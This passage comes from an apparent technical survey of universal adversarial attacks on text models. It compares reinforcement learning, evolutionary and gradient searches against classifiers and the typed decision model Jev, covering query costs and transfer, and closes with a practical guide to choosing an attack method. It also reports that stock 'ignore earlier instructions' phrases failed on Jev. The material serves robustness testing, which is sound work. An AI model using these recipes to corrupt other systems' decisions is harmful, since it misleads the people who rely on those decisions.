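| MNLI mismatched | Untrained | 2.10% | 32 | 0.63 | 4.2% |
| MNLI mismatched | Trained | 0.80% | 16 | 0.73 | 3.0% |

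### What training adds

If the SNLI classifier was right on 90% of pairs before the attack, the untrained attack would lower accuracy by about 84 points, and training would add less than 4. Nearly all of the effect comes from BERT's suggestions and the search through them, neither of which learns from the target's outputs on other inputs. A tester could measure how much BERT's suggestions contribute by running the same search with random tokens.

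Put more favourably, training removed between 62% and 70% of the untrained attack's failures. The standard errors for the trained attack are 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the choice of test inputs alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But these errors don't cover the variation between training runs. Training also halved the number of queries on the mismatched data but slightly increased it on the matched data.

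The control can't show a large benefit from training when the untrained attack already succeeds almost every time. A harder test, with one candidate per position or a limit of five queries, would leave more room for training to help. For example, training raised XARELLO's success rate on fact-checking by only 13 points, but cut the number of queries by a factor of ten. The benefit was also large for Vijayaraghavan and Roy, whose network writes a new text directly instead of trying many replacements on the target. Training probably matters most when the attacker can make only a few queries per input.

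*RL-ATTACK* also applies its method to chat models, where training strengthened the attack in every reported comparison, though sometimes only slightly. On this generative task, it compares 99 training settings, covering every combination of the three rewards, 11 similarity weights and three limits on the number of edits. No setting was consistently best, and accuracy after attack ranged from 64% to 80%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

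The comparison used only 50 inputs, so each result has a standard error of about 6 points and a small advantage would have been hard to detect. Still, some of the 99 settings gave no weight to the target's errors and rewarded only similarity to the original. If these settings were not consistently worse, the attack reward can't have contributed much on this task.

Choosing between trained generators was just as unreliable. Four scored the same on the 50 inputs but left accuracy on other inputs between 2% and 22%. A tester who trains several generators therefore needs more than 50 inputs to choose between them.

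### Do the edits keep the meaning?

The trained attack on inference models has average similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.73. These are cosine similarities from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a network that turns each text into a vector, and a score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Training didn't reward similarity in the inference experiments. The scores are still higher than those of the untrained attack, probably because the trained attack changed fewer words.

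Other attacks use a wide range of limits. Sabir and colleagues accept a USE score above 0.60, while the paraphrase experiments use a limit of 0.8 with a different encoder. Morris and colleagues had people judge texts at several limits, and on average the judges agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. That figure also comes from another encoder, so it isn't directly comparable to a USE score, but it suggests that many attacks set their limits too low.

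A higher limit would not solve the problem, because similarity scores often don't reflect a reversed meaning. For news texts, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that replacing words with antonyms lowered the average similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. A score can also fall when the meaning is still clear. Changing "people." to "peopleg" may lower the score of a short sentence considerably, but any reader will still understand it.

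The way *RL-ATTACK* generates replacements is another reason for doubt. It uses BERT, which suggests words that fit the context even if they change the meaning. In "a man is sleeping", "running" fits as well as "dozing". In the human evaluation for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people tended to disagree that replacements preserved the meaning. The paper concludes that taking the top 48 or 50 suggestions from such a model doesn't work without also limiting word similarity. *RL-ATTACK* takes the top 40 and constrains neither word similarity nor grammar.

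In natural language inference, replacing "sleeping" with "running" or adding "nobody" can change the correct answer. *RL-ATTACK* reports no human check of the labels, so the number of such cases is unknown.

Even a moderate share of invalid cases would lower the success rate noticeably. If the attack changed the answer on 88 of 90 pairs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and people found that the new answer was right for 30% of the 88, the success rate would fall from 98% to 68%. The comparison with the untrained generator is even more sensitive, because a five-point difference between the two attacks in the share of invalid cases could cancel out the 3.7-point gain from training on SNLI.

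## Evolutionary search with queries alone

A tester can also search for an attack text without training a generator or computing any gradients. An evolutionary search keeps a collection of whole texts, makes altered copies of the best ones, tries the copies on the target model, and repeats the process.

### Mutation, selection and recombination

The collection is called the population, each round is a generation, and a candidate's score is its fitness. Fitness plays the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an early version that attacks one text at a time. The program picks two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness. It builds a child by taking each word from one parent or the other (recombination, or crossover), then makes a random change (mutation). The best text passes into the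 next generation unchanged so that it isn't lost.

Suppose the attack text "river copper seldom" gives the wrong answer an average probability of 0.30, and "lantern copper quietly" gives it 0.26. Recombination might produce "river copper quietly", which becomes a likely parent if it scores 0.41. If a mutation turns it into "river window quietly" and the score drops to 0.12, that version soon disappears. "Copper" stays in the population although nobody has measured its effect separately. The population can also hold several good combinations, which the table of independent positions can't do.

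Choosing parents in proportion to fitness works poorly when the scores are close together. If 16 texts have scores evenly spread from 0.40 to 0.48, the best becomes a parent 6.8% of the time and the worst 5.7%. Choosing by rank widens this gap. With weights running from 16 for the best text down to 1 for the worst, the best is chosen 11.8% of the time and the worst 0.7%.

The starting population also needs some variety. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses 60 candidates, each made by applying five random word changes to the original text.

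### Evolving a rule for misspellings

Evolutionary search produced a universal attack on text classifiers as early as January 2019. *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* (Li, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) evolved a rule for misspelling film reviews. The rule is a sequence of small procedures, each of which looks for certain letters in a word and swaps them, deletes one or inserts another. For example, one turns "film" into "filam". The rule runs these procedures in order and makes at most five changes to a review. Like a rewriting policy, it edits each review differently, but applying it takes no queries.

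In this method, called coevolution, the population consists of single procedures, and the program builds each rule from a random selection of them. It scores each procedure separately on the average success of the rules that contained it and on how often it found something to change. After each generation, new random procedures replace the 20% with the lowest success and the 20% that changed texts least often. A useless procedure scores too high when it shares a rule with good ones, but averaging over many rules reduces this problem.

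After 100 generations, the best rule made a classifier mislabel 38.67% of reviews, compared with 9.29% for a random search. The method reached just over 20% on another network. Rules with few procedures did worse, probably because they often matched no letters. Even a rule with 30 procedures made all five changes in only 26% of reviews.

Li and colleagues describe the attack as using no information from the model. It used no weights, gradients or training data, but the search needed the model's predicted labels because the success score counted how often the predicted class changed. They also don't describe any held-out reviews, so choosing the best rule may have inflated the result somewhat.

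### Typed decision models

Liu and colleagues used evolutionary search against Jev, a typed decision model that the company TypeSafe released on 15 September 2026. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define these models by their inputs and outputs. The caller sends a state, which is the text or data to judge, and one or more questions, each with a list of allowed answers. The model returns a probability for every allowed answer and writes no text. The caller can supply new questions and answers with each request, whereas an ordinary classifier learns a fixed list of labels in training.

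Jev accepts three kinds of question, according to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*: whether a statement is true, which option on a list applies, and where the state falls on a scale. One request can contain several questions, and Jev answers each independently.

Reading probabilities for allowed answers from a language model is an older idea. Tang and Zheng found no evidence in 28 early papers that the new interface makes answers more accurate. They found that Jev's clearest gains were in speed and cost. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), the mean response time was 0.36 seconds, and 217.9 million input tokens cost $9.15. Other developers have since released similar models. By November 2026, *SO-Arena* (2026) could test 16 models with downloadable weights, and all of them answered within 0.3 seconds on one graphics processor. The strongest models of this kind scored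 about ten points below GPT-6 Luna, a much slower general model.

### Cheap candidates or a good writer

Liu and colleagues could send Jev about 65,000 queries an hour, or 18 a second, with six to eight requests running in parallel. A program can change a word in a text much faster than that, so Jev's speed limits how fast the search runs. If a language model wrote the candidates instead, at two seconds each, writing 2,000 of them one after another would take over an hour, while Jev could judge them in about two minutes.

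The model that writes candidates could also cost far more than the target. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a decision by GPT-6.1 cost about 73 times as much as one by Jev. At that ratio, nearly all of a search's budget would go to writing candidates. The imbalance is smaller in a universal search, because testing a candidate on ten documents takes ten queries to the target.

But a method that writes better candidate text may need far fewer attempts. *JevOut* (2026) optimised natural-sounding context separately for each decision, with at most 64 evaluations of the target, and flipped 312 of 508 correct Jev decisions (61%). Liu and colleagues flipped 32% of single documents with up to 2,000 queries each. The comparison doesn't settle which approach is better, because Liu and colleagues' task was harder in some ways: they attacked only confident answers and allowed at most 32 tokens.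 It does show that a fast target is not enough reason to prefer edits that take little compute to generate.

Speed and feedback don't help a search much when it has few candidates. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested Jev on 510 cases in which malicious content was designed to make it choose a particular action. Their adaptive attack, which searched 72 combinations of templates, raised the success rate only from 1.8% to 3.5%. More generally, *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) found that the best search method depends on the query budget and the target model.

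### How the search on Jev works

The search by Liu and colleagues begins with a short handwritten text. In each generation, it makes 64 new candidates from the best 16 texts so far, choosing higher-ranked texts more often. Each candidate gets one to three edits. An edit can replace, insert, delete, swap or copy words, add random characters, or combine the text with another of the 16. After every ten generations without improvement, the search adds one more edit per candidate to explore further from the current texts.

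The fitness of a universal attack text is the mean probability of the wrong answer over the ten search documents. The program ranks candidates with a mean above 0.5 ahead of all others. Within each group, it subtracts 0.0025 per token from the mean, so a 20-token text needs a mean 0.025 higher to rank equally with a 10-token text. Every request also contains three other versions of the question, and the program uses their answers only to break ties.

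When the best candidate exceeds 0.5, the program confirms it with the three repeat measurements described earlier. It then tries deleting words one by one, from right to left, and keeps each deletion that leaves the mean above 0.5. The search returns the shortened text if it passes the same confirmation, and the longer text otherwise. A search that never succeeds stops after 5,000 candidates, or about 78 generations.

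Confirmation guards against false successes at the end, but noise also affects which texts survive before then. If single queries are as noisy as those for attacked emails, the top scorer among 64 equally good candidates would score about 0.08 too high. Averaging over ten documents cuts this to about 0.03 if the errors are independent. However, the published algorithm scores only new candidates, so a text with a lucky score keeps it and may displace better ones. Scoring the best 16 again in every generation would correct this but would require 25% more queries.

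The stopping rule probably makes the attack look weaker than it could be. In the seven universal searches that passed 0.5, the finished texts gave the wrong answer a mean probability of only 0.44 to 0.55 on held-out documents. Many of these documents were therefore close to the point where the answer changes, and searching until the budget ran out might have changed the answer on more of them. To estimate the worst case, a tester should let the search continue and use a separate selection set to choose among the best texts.

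With label-only access, the search would probably have stalled at the start, as a trained generator stalls when no candidate receives a reward. The starting text flipped no held-out documents in any of the nine main datasets, so almost every early candidate would have had a fitness of 0.

A comparison on three emails, with 1,500 queries per search, shows how much the scores help. Random changes to the starting text, made without using the scores, never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best text and does not recombine texts, flipped one email after 964 queries and reached 0.25 and 0.26 on the other two. The evolutionary search flipped the same email after 1,089 queries and reached 0.48 on both of the others. Using the scores clearly helps, but three emails are too few to show how much the population and recombination add.

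### Results

Before running any search, Liu and colleagues tried fixed phrases known from attacks on language models. These were requests for the wrong answer, commands to ignore earlier instructions, and imitations of Jev's own output. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests, each comparing an email containing the phrase with a clean version. The tests covered about 960 different attacked emails, because each was tested 8 or 12 times, with repeats and four versions of the question. This is still good evidence that these phrases don't work on Jev.

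The search for single documents used 20 documents from each of nine datasets. Jev had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.8 on every document. The search flipped Jev's answer on 58 of the 180 documents (32%). When each of those 58 was tested with ten fresh queries, the answer flipped at least six times for 50 of them, so 28% is the more cautious figure. Half of the successful searches needed more than about 1,380 queries, and the success rate was still rising at the limit of 2,000.

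The universal attack texts, one per dataset, flipped 114 of 264 held-out documents (43%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 49%), while neutral text flipped none. Success ranged from 10% on news articles and on scientific abstracts to 67% on patents. The news and abstract datasets were also the only ones where the search used all 5,000 candidates without passing 0.5. On the other seven datasets, the attack texts flipped 108 of 204 documents (53%).

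The published interval treats the 264 documents as independent, although they share only nine attack texts. Treating each dataset's success rate as one observation instead gives an interval of roughly 27% to 60%. This second interval better indicates what a tester might find on a similar new dataset.

Surprisingly, the universal text flipped 63% of encyclopedia entries, while texts made for single entries flipped 5%. The difference in search budget may explain much of this gap. Every universal search that passed 0.5 took more than 2,000 candidates to finish, so the searches for single documents may have stopped too early. Averaging over ten documents also gave the universal search less noisy scores.

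The starting text also contributed to these results. In earlier searches on the same set of emails, 1 of 8 cases succeeded when the starting text commanded Jev to give the wrong answer, and 4 of 8 succeeded when it claimed that somebody had already established the answer. Liu and colleagues then wrote new starting texts that resembled the successful results, and used one of them for all nine datasets. A tester attacking an unfamiliar model has no earlier results to work from and should allow for exploratory searches. On emails, the exploratory searches took 47,183 queries and cost $2.48.

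### What a universal search costs

The table compares the two kinds of search on the nine datasets. The costs are averages over the searches that Liu and colleagues ran.

| | One attack text per dataset | One search per document |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of candidates | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Queries per candidate | 10 | 1 |
| Maximum number of queries | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Average cost of a search | $3.00 | $0.14 |
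| Documents flipped | 43% | 32% |

At full budgets, one universal search uses as many queries as 25 single-document searches. In practice, searches often stopped early, and a universal search cost about as much as 22 single-document searches. The universal texts also succeeded more often, so the break-even point is lower when measured by cost per flipped document. Single-document searches cost about 43 cents per flip, and a universal text matches that after about 16 documents.

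These averages don't apply to every dataset. On the news articles and the abstracts, the universal texts flipped only 10% of documents, while separate searches flipped 30% of the articles and 40% of the abstracts. An attacker who needs to flip one particular article would do better to run a separate search on it, provided they can query the model with it.

TypeSafe charges by the input token, so longer documents cost more. At $0.042 per million tokens, making 50,000 queries with scientific papers of 2,831 tokens each costs about $6. When the documents are 15-token questions, sending them costs only 3 cents, and most of the bill is for the developer's own questions. On a more expensive model, the same method soon becomes too expensive for a small test. At the batch prices in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, 50,000 decisions by GPT-6.1 would cost about $490, compared with about $7 for Jev.

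The savings also depend on how long the attack text keeps working. Liu and colleagues attacked a version of Jev dated 17 September 2026. When *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* repeated 2,783 Jev decisions after five days, 3.7% of the answers had changed. In the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, about 1% of answers changed on identical repeats, so random variation may not explain the whole difference. A tester who reuses an old attack text should retest it on held-out documents before relying on its earlier success rate.

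## How the methods compare

A tester who has the target's weights can use any of the three kinds of search. With black-box access, only reinforcement learning and evolutionary search can run directly on the target, and gradient search needs a substitute model. The table lists one study for each method. The studies attacked different models on different tasks, so their results show what each method can achieve but can't be used to rank the methods.

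| | Gradient search | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Wallace and colleagues | *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* | Liu and colleagues |
| Access during the search | Weights | Probabilities of the labels and of the attack text | Probabilities of the allowed answers |
| Cost of a search | 60 runs over a batch and one gradient for each pass through three words | 6,400 scored examples | Up to 50,000 queries |
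| Result on new inputs | Three words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29% | Four tokens cut accuracy by 19 points on average over five tasks | 10 to 27 tokens flipped 43% of documents |
| Naturalness | Nonsense, unless the tester restricts the words | Fluency penalty, but no guarantee of readable text | Mostly ordinary words in an odd order |
| Reuse | 4% to 50% success on other reading comprehension models | About half of the effect on other small models, leaving out one task | 18% of documents flipped on other tasks of the same model |

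The resources the methods need aren't directly comparable either. A gradient search takes computing time on the tester's own machine, while queries to a paid service cost money. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SEP-Attack* that the provider may also limit the number of queries or detect the attack.

How natural an attack text reads probably depends more on the words the tester allows than on the search method. The attack texts for Jev consist mostly of ordinary words because the search drew on a short list of them. A gradient search restricted to that list would also produce texts made mostly of ordinary words.

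### Four tokens on one model

Soor, Ghosh and Sur come closest to a direct comparison in two papers that attack Qwen2-1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* compares reinforcement learning with gradient triggers, which are attack texts found by gradient search. Their other paper compares the Gumbel-Softmax search with gradient triggers.

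The five tasks are film review sentiment (SST-2), natural language inference (RTE), recognising paraphrases (MRPC), yes/no questions (BoolQ) and physical common sense (PIQA). The table shows how far four-token attack texts lowered accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Gradient triggers (reinforcement learning paper) | Gumbel-Softmax | Gradient triggers (Gumbel-Softmax paper) |
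|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 14 | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| RTE | 22 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| MRPC | 46 | 21 | 28 | 3 |
| BoolQ | 11 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| PIQA | 4 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 19.4 | 13.4 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean without MRPC | 12.8 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 1.3 |

Accuracy is the safer measure for comparing the methods, because both papers are inconsistent about whether a rise or a fall in their confidence measures indicates a stronger attack. For example, the Gumbel-Softmax paper first describes a fall in the correct label's calibrated log-probability as a sign of a strong attack, but later describes a rise that way.

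Reinforcement learning beat the gradient triggers on four of the five tasks, and its mean was 6 points higher. But most of this lead comes from MRPC, where the model probably gave nearly every pair the same label. Without MRPC, the lead shrinks to 1.3 points, and the Gumbel-Softmax search does about as well as the stronger set of gradient triggers.

A gap of 1.3 points could easily be chance. The Gumbel-Softmax paper probably used 128 test examples per task, because every accuracy change it reports to three decimals for prompts without worked examples matches a whole number of examples out of 128. If the reinforcement learning paper used as many, the four remaining tasks had 512 in total. If exactly one of the two attacks made the model fail on a fifth of these, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 2 points.

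The inconsistent results for gradient triggers are a bigger problem for the comparison. The triggers lowered accuracy by an average of 13.4 points in one paper and 1.6 in the other, although both used the same model, tasks and number of tokens. This difference is about twice reinforcement learning's lead over its baseline. The Gumbel-Softmax paper describes its baseline as the weaker nearest-word method, which may explain the difference. It also required one trigger to work on all five tasks, and the reinforcement learning paper doesn't say clearly whether its gradient triggers had to do the same.

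Even the weaker trigger, with the same four tokens, lowered accuracy on MRPC by 41 points when the prompt contained four worked examples. Testing a baseline with only one prompt may therefore underestimate its strength.

Reinforcement learning's lead over the Gumbel-Softmax search grew with longer attack texts. It averaged 20.0 points with six tokens and 21.4 with ten, while the Gumbel-Softmax search averaged 10.0 and 10.6. A longer text gives a search more options, so the drop in the Gumbel-Softmax average from 14.6 with shorter texts to 10.0 with six tokens suggests that this search missed stronger texts. Part of the gap between the methods may also come from label words such as "no", which perhaps only the Gumbel-Softmax search blocked.

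### What a fair comparison would equalise

No published study appears to have compared gradient search, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search on one target with equal budgets. Such a study would keep the model version, prompt, attack position, maximum attack length and list of allowed words the same for every method. It would also give every method the same three sets of inputs, one each for searching, selecting and measuring.

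The budget should count every run of the target on an input. A gradient also needs a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so computing the gradient for one input counts as about three runs. With a budget of 64,000 runs, the tester could afford any of these searches:

- Gradient search: about 32 passes through a three-word text, with a batch of 32 inputs and a shortlist of 20 words per position.
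- Reinforcement learning: 2,000 updates, with 32 candidates per update and one input per candidate.
- Evolutionary search: 100 generations of 64 candidates, with ten inputs per candidate.
- Random search: the best of 6,400 texts, with ten inputs each.

The random search shows how much the other methods gain from learning. On a paid service, the tester would drop the gradient search or run it on a substitute model. In the second case, the comparison would measure the quality of the substitute as well as that of the search.

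Research on attacks that edit one text at a time suggests that giving methods equal budgets can change their ranking. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, attacked 63 models with synonym swaps. On news articles, an evolutionary search succeeded in 82.4% of cases and a greedy search in 69.1%, but the evolutionary search used 381 queries per text and the greedy one 176, so these figures can't show which would succeed more often with the same number of queries. *Searching for a Search Method*, which compares methods while holding either the set of possible edits or the search budget constant, finds that evolutionary search is often slower and less successful than simple greedy methods.

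The study should also repeat each search several times, because a single run can miss a much better attack text. When Liu and colleagues searched on news articles, they found a text that flipped the model's answer for only 10% of them. They then added a text they had found on full scientific papers to the news articles. It flipped the answer for at least 90% of the 20 articles they tested, even though the question had changed from one about computer science to whether the article was about sport. The same happened with scientific abstracts. The low success rates on these two datasets were therefore due more to the search than to any robustness of the model.

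### Moving an attack to another model

An attack text found with gradients works on a closed model only if it transfers from the models used to find it. Wallace and colleagues tested such transfer on natural language inference. They searched for attack words using two models, then tested the words on those two and a third. For entailment pairs, the five best words lowered accuracy by an average of 89 points on each of the first two models and 90 points on the third.

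The attack transferred almost perfectly, but under favourable conditions. All three models were trained on the same dataset, and the third had the same architecture as one of the others but different word embeddings. The attack also relied on words associated with particular labels in the dataset, so any model trained on it is likely to share the weakness.

Transfer was less reliable in reading comprehension, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. The attack text contained an answer chosen in advance, and the attack succeeded if the model returned exactly that answer. For questions beginning with "who", the success rate was 48.3% on the model used in the search and between 4.2% and 21.9% on three others. For "why" questions, the success rate was higher on one of the other models (49.7%) than on the model used in the search (31.6%).

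Wallace and colleagues then searched with two copies of the original model, trained from different random starts. For "who" questions, this lowered success on the original model to 34.4% but raised it on all three other models, in one case from 15.4% to 33.5%. Results for "when" and "where" questions were mixed, but across all three question types, transfer improved in seven of nine comparisons.

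Wallace and colleagues also improved the attack texts by removing words. They queried one of the other models while deleting tokens and kept the most effective shortened versions. For "why" questions, success on that model rose from 49.7% to 72.9%. The original texts apparently contained words that suited only the first model. A tester can do the same with a closed model by using gradients on a substitute to find a text, then trimming it with queries to the target. Trying each single-token deletion from a ten-token text on ten inputs takes only 100 queries. The tester should then measure the trimmed text on new inputs.

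Song and colleagues took the natural-sounding attack texts they had used on an LSTM sentiment classifier and tested them on a BERT classifier trained on the same reviews. BERT's accuracy fell by 14 to 51 points, depending on the text. The accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different set of film reviews fell by 18 to 34 points.

### Transfer between small language models

*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* gives transfer results for Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama, three small open models. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for four-token texts, first over all five tasks and then without MRPC.

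| Model used in the search | Tested on Qwen2-1.5B | Tested on Phi-1.5 | Tested on TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 19.4 / 12.8 | 18.8 / 12.0 | 5.8 / 4.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 13.4 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 12.0 | −0.2 / −2.3 |
| TinyLlama | 17.6 / 9.5 | 15.8 / 9.0 | 18.4 / 11.5 |

Excluding MRPC, an attack text lowered accuracy by about 12 points on the model used to find it and by about 6 on the others. The text found on TinyLlama worked fairly well on the other two models, but the texts found on those models had little effect on TinyLlama.

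TinyLlama's results are hard to interpret because its accuracy was close to chance on four of the five tasks before any attack. When accuracy is at chance, a text can change many answers and leave accuracy about the same. The text found on Phi-1.5 even raised TinyLlama's accuracy on yes/no questions by 15 points. Testers can detect such effects by reporting the share of answers that changed as well as accuracy.

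The Gumbel-Softmax texts transferred well by the same measure. Soor and colleagues found four tokens on Qwen2-1.5B that lowered accuracy by 18.0 points on Phi-1.5 and 13.9 on TinyLlama, or by 11.2 and 7.2 points when MRPC is excluded. However, on each of SST-2, RTE and MRPC, their texts of four, six and ten tokens all lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy by exactly the same amount. This would happen if Phi-1.5 gave every input the same label after each of these texts, so the texts may all have triggered one general weakness of Phi-1.5.

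The abstract of the reinforcement learning paper states that its attack texts transfer better than earlier triggers, but the paper compares them with earlier methods only on Qwen2-1.5B, the model used in the search. The Gumbel-Softmax paper tests earlier triggers on other models. Those triggers lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on Phi-1.5 and 2.8 on TinyLlama, but they had barely worked on Qwen2-1.5B either, so the results give little evidence of how well a strong gradient trigger would transfer.

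### Choosing substitute models

Yuan and colleagues studied which differences between models hinder transfer. They attacked each of their 63 models, took 500 edited texts that had fooled it, and counted how many also fooled each of the other models. They varied one property at a time and compared the result with transfer between two models that differed only in their random starting values.

The way a model splits text into tokens affected transfer most. In the greedy attack on news articles, a difference in tokenisation lowered the transfer rate by 29 points, a difference in architecture by 20, in word embeddings by 9 and in the number of layers by 7. The order was the same for the evolutionary attack, but no effect exceeded 3 points.

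Texts that fooled an LSTM also fooled BERT-family models in 19% of cases, compared with 36% for transfer from BERT-family models to the LSTM. Attacks developed on an old, small substitute will therefore probably transfer poorly to a modern closed model.

Attacking several substitute models at once works better than attacking one. Yuan and colleagues averaged the models' scores and found little gain beyond six models. Adding models that split text differently is more useful than adding models that differ only in depth.

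A simple average of the substitute models' margins can hide a model that the attack doesn't fool. A model's margin is the probability it gives the correct label minus the highest probability it gives any other label. If the margins are −0.6, −0.1 and 0.4 for three models, the average is −0.1 and the group as a whole gives the wrong answer, although the third model is still right. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the weighted sum is +0.1, so the search would continue. *SEP-Attack* uses several sets of weights to produce varied edited texts, then selects those most likely to transfer. It attacks single texts, but a tester could average the margins over many inputs to find a universal text.

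Yuan and colleagues also turned what they learned from six models into universal rules for replacing words. Each rule applies to one label. For example, one rule for positive film reviews replaces "brilliant" with "brainy". Applying the rules requires no queries to the target model, but changes up to 30% of the words. The table compares the rules with the two attacks that query the target for every text.

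| Target | Rules, no queries | Greedy search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 69.1% (176 queries) | 82.4% (381 queries) |
| News, BERT | 33.0% | 33.2% (178 queries) | 65.5% (498 queries) |
| Film reviews, all 63 models | 87.7% | 92.0% (98 queries) | 95.8% (131 queries) |
| Film reviews, BERT | 58.3% | 78.5% (98 queries) | 92.8% (167 queries) |

On average, the rules did as well as the greedy search on news and nearly as well on film reviews. The evolutionary search had its largest advantage on BERT, so querying the target seems most worthwhile when it is harder to fool. The six models used to find the rules came from the same pool of 63 models as the targets, which may have favoured the rules. But in natural language inference, rules also matched a query-based attack on three models outside the pool, with success rates of 68% to 74%.

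### Transfer to current models

More recent results are less encouraging. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested gradient-based attacks on the safety training of 13 open chat models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently, even between two sizes of the same model. For this type of attack, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that similarity between prompts predicts transfer only weakly, while the shift that the attack text causes in the model's internal activations predicts it much better. Testers can't measure this shift on a closed model, so they have to try the text to see whether it transfers.

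Attacks transfer worst between models when they change a model's internal numbers instead of its input text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that soft prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors, worked only on the language model used to train them. In image classifiers, universal patterns added to the image worked about as well on other models as on the original, while attacks on an internal layer failed even on models with the same architecture.

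In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on typed decision models. They made about 10,000 edited texts while querying Jev, then tried them on five other models. Each original text had seven or eight edited versions on average, and an attack counted as successful if any version worked. The success rate was 69.7% on Jev and 39% to 52% on the others.

Many of these successes were not real errors. Lan and colleagues had two language models answer the edited questions and accepted an attack only if both still gave the original correct answer. This reduced the success rate to 36.6% on Jev and to between 12.5% and 22.5% on the other five models, with a proportionally larger drop than Jev's on four of them. If an edit changes the correct answer, any good model should change its answer too, so the attack appears to transfer well. A high transfer rate is therefore a reason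 to check more carefully whether the edits changed the correct answers.

### Transfer between tasks

When a model handles many tasks, attack texts can also be tested for transfer between tasks. Liu and colleagues applied each of their nine attack texts for Jev to the other eight datasets, which used different questions. On average, the texts flipped the model's answer for 18% of documents.

This average depends heavily on the text found on full scientific papers, which flipped 90% to 100% of documents in five datasets and 45% in a sixth. Without it, the average would be at most about 13%. Of the 72 combinations of text and dataset, 11 had a success rate of at least 50%. Trying a handful of texts from other tasks is still worthwhile, because testing eight texts on 20 documents, with three queries per pair, takes only 480 queries, about 1% of the maximum for a new universal search.

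### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on the tester's access and query budget:

- If the tester has the weights, they should start with a gradient search, test a generous shortlist of words at each position and repeat the search from several starting texts. They can then run an evolutionary search on the same model to check whether the gradient search missed something.
- If the service returns probabilities and the tester can afford at least 20,000 queries, an evolutionary search over a short list of harmless words is the simplest option. The successful universal searches on Jev all exceeded this number. Reinforcement learning can use the same list, but it has more settings to tune, and there is no clear evidence that it finds stronger texts. It makes more sense when the tester wants a generator that writes fluent phrases or a policy that rewrites each input.
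- If the tester can afford only a few thousand queries, they should first try texts found on substitute models or other tasks, then use the remaining queries to delete and replace words in the best one.
- If the service returns only labels, the tester needs a starting text that already flips a few answers. Transfer is a good way to find one, and an evolutionary search can then try to increase the share of flipped answers.
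- If the tester can't query the target during the search at all, they should attack about six substitute models that split text in different ways, and prepare several attack texts. If all of them fail, the target may still be vulnerable to a direct search.

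## What a successful attack shows about the model

A drop in accuracy shows that an attack text changes the model's answers, but not why. The model may have learned to associate certain words with a label, or the text may cause the model to give every input the same answer. These explanations support different claims about the model, and a few hundred more queries are often enough to distinguish them.

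### Four checks

1. Count the wrong answers. For each correct label, the tester counts how often the model gives each possible answer, with and without the attack text. The resulting table is a confusion matrix.
2. Find the words that carry the effect, by deleting or replacing them one at a time.
3. Shuffle the words several times. If the shuffled texts still work, the model is reacting to individual words. If they don't, the order matters too.
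4. Check whether the same words predict the label in the training data. If they do, the model probably learned the link there.

The usual measure for the fourth check is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ].

Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, and a word occurs 900 times, 870 of them with "contradiction". We would expect 300 by chance, so the PMI is ln(870/300) = 1.06, close to the maximum of ln 3 = 1.10. A word that occurs only three times, always with "contradiction", reaches the maximum, although three occurrences are very little evidence. Adding 100 to each word's count with each label reduces the scores of rare words much more than those of common ones. The common word then scores ln(970/400) = 0.89 and the rare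 one ln(103/101) = 0.02.

### Annotation habits in inference data

For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. An easy way to write a false sentence about people in a photo is to say that nobody is there or that they are sleeping. Habits like this leave dataset artefacts, which are words that predict one label regardless of the caption. A model can then learn to rely on these words instead of comparing the sentence with the caption.

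Wallace and colleagues found this pattern in their attacks on SNLI models. Each attack word pushed one model towards a particular wrong answer. Adding "never" made the model label 95.9% of entailment pairs as contradictions, while "sad" and "scared" made it label about 94% of them as neutral. The attack words ranked high by PMI with those labels, which Wallace and colleagues computed after adding 100 to each count. All ten words that pushed models towards "contradiction" were above the 97th percentile for that label, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten words for "neutral" were above the 98th.

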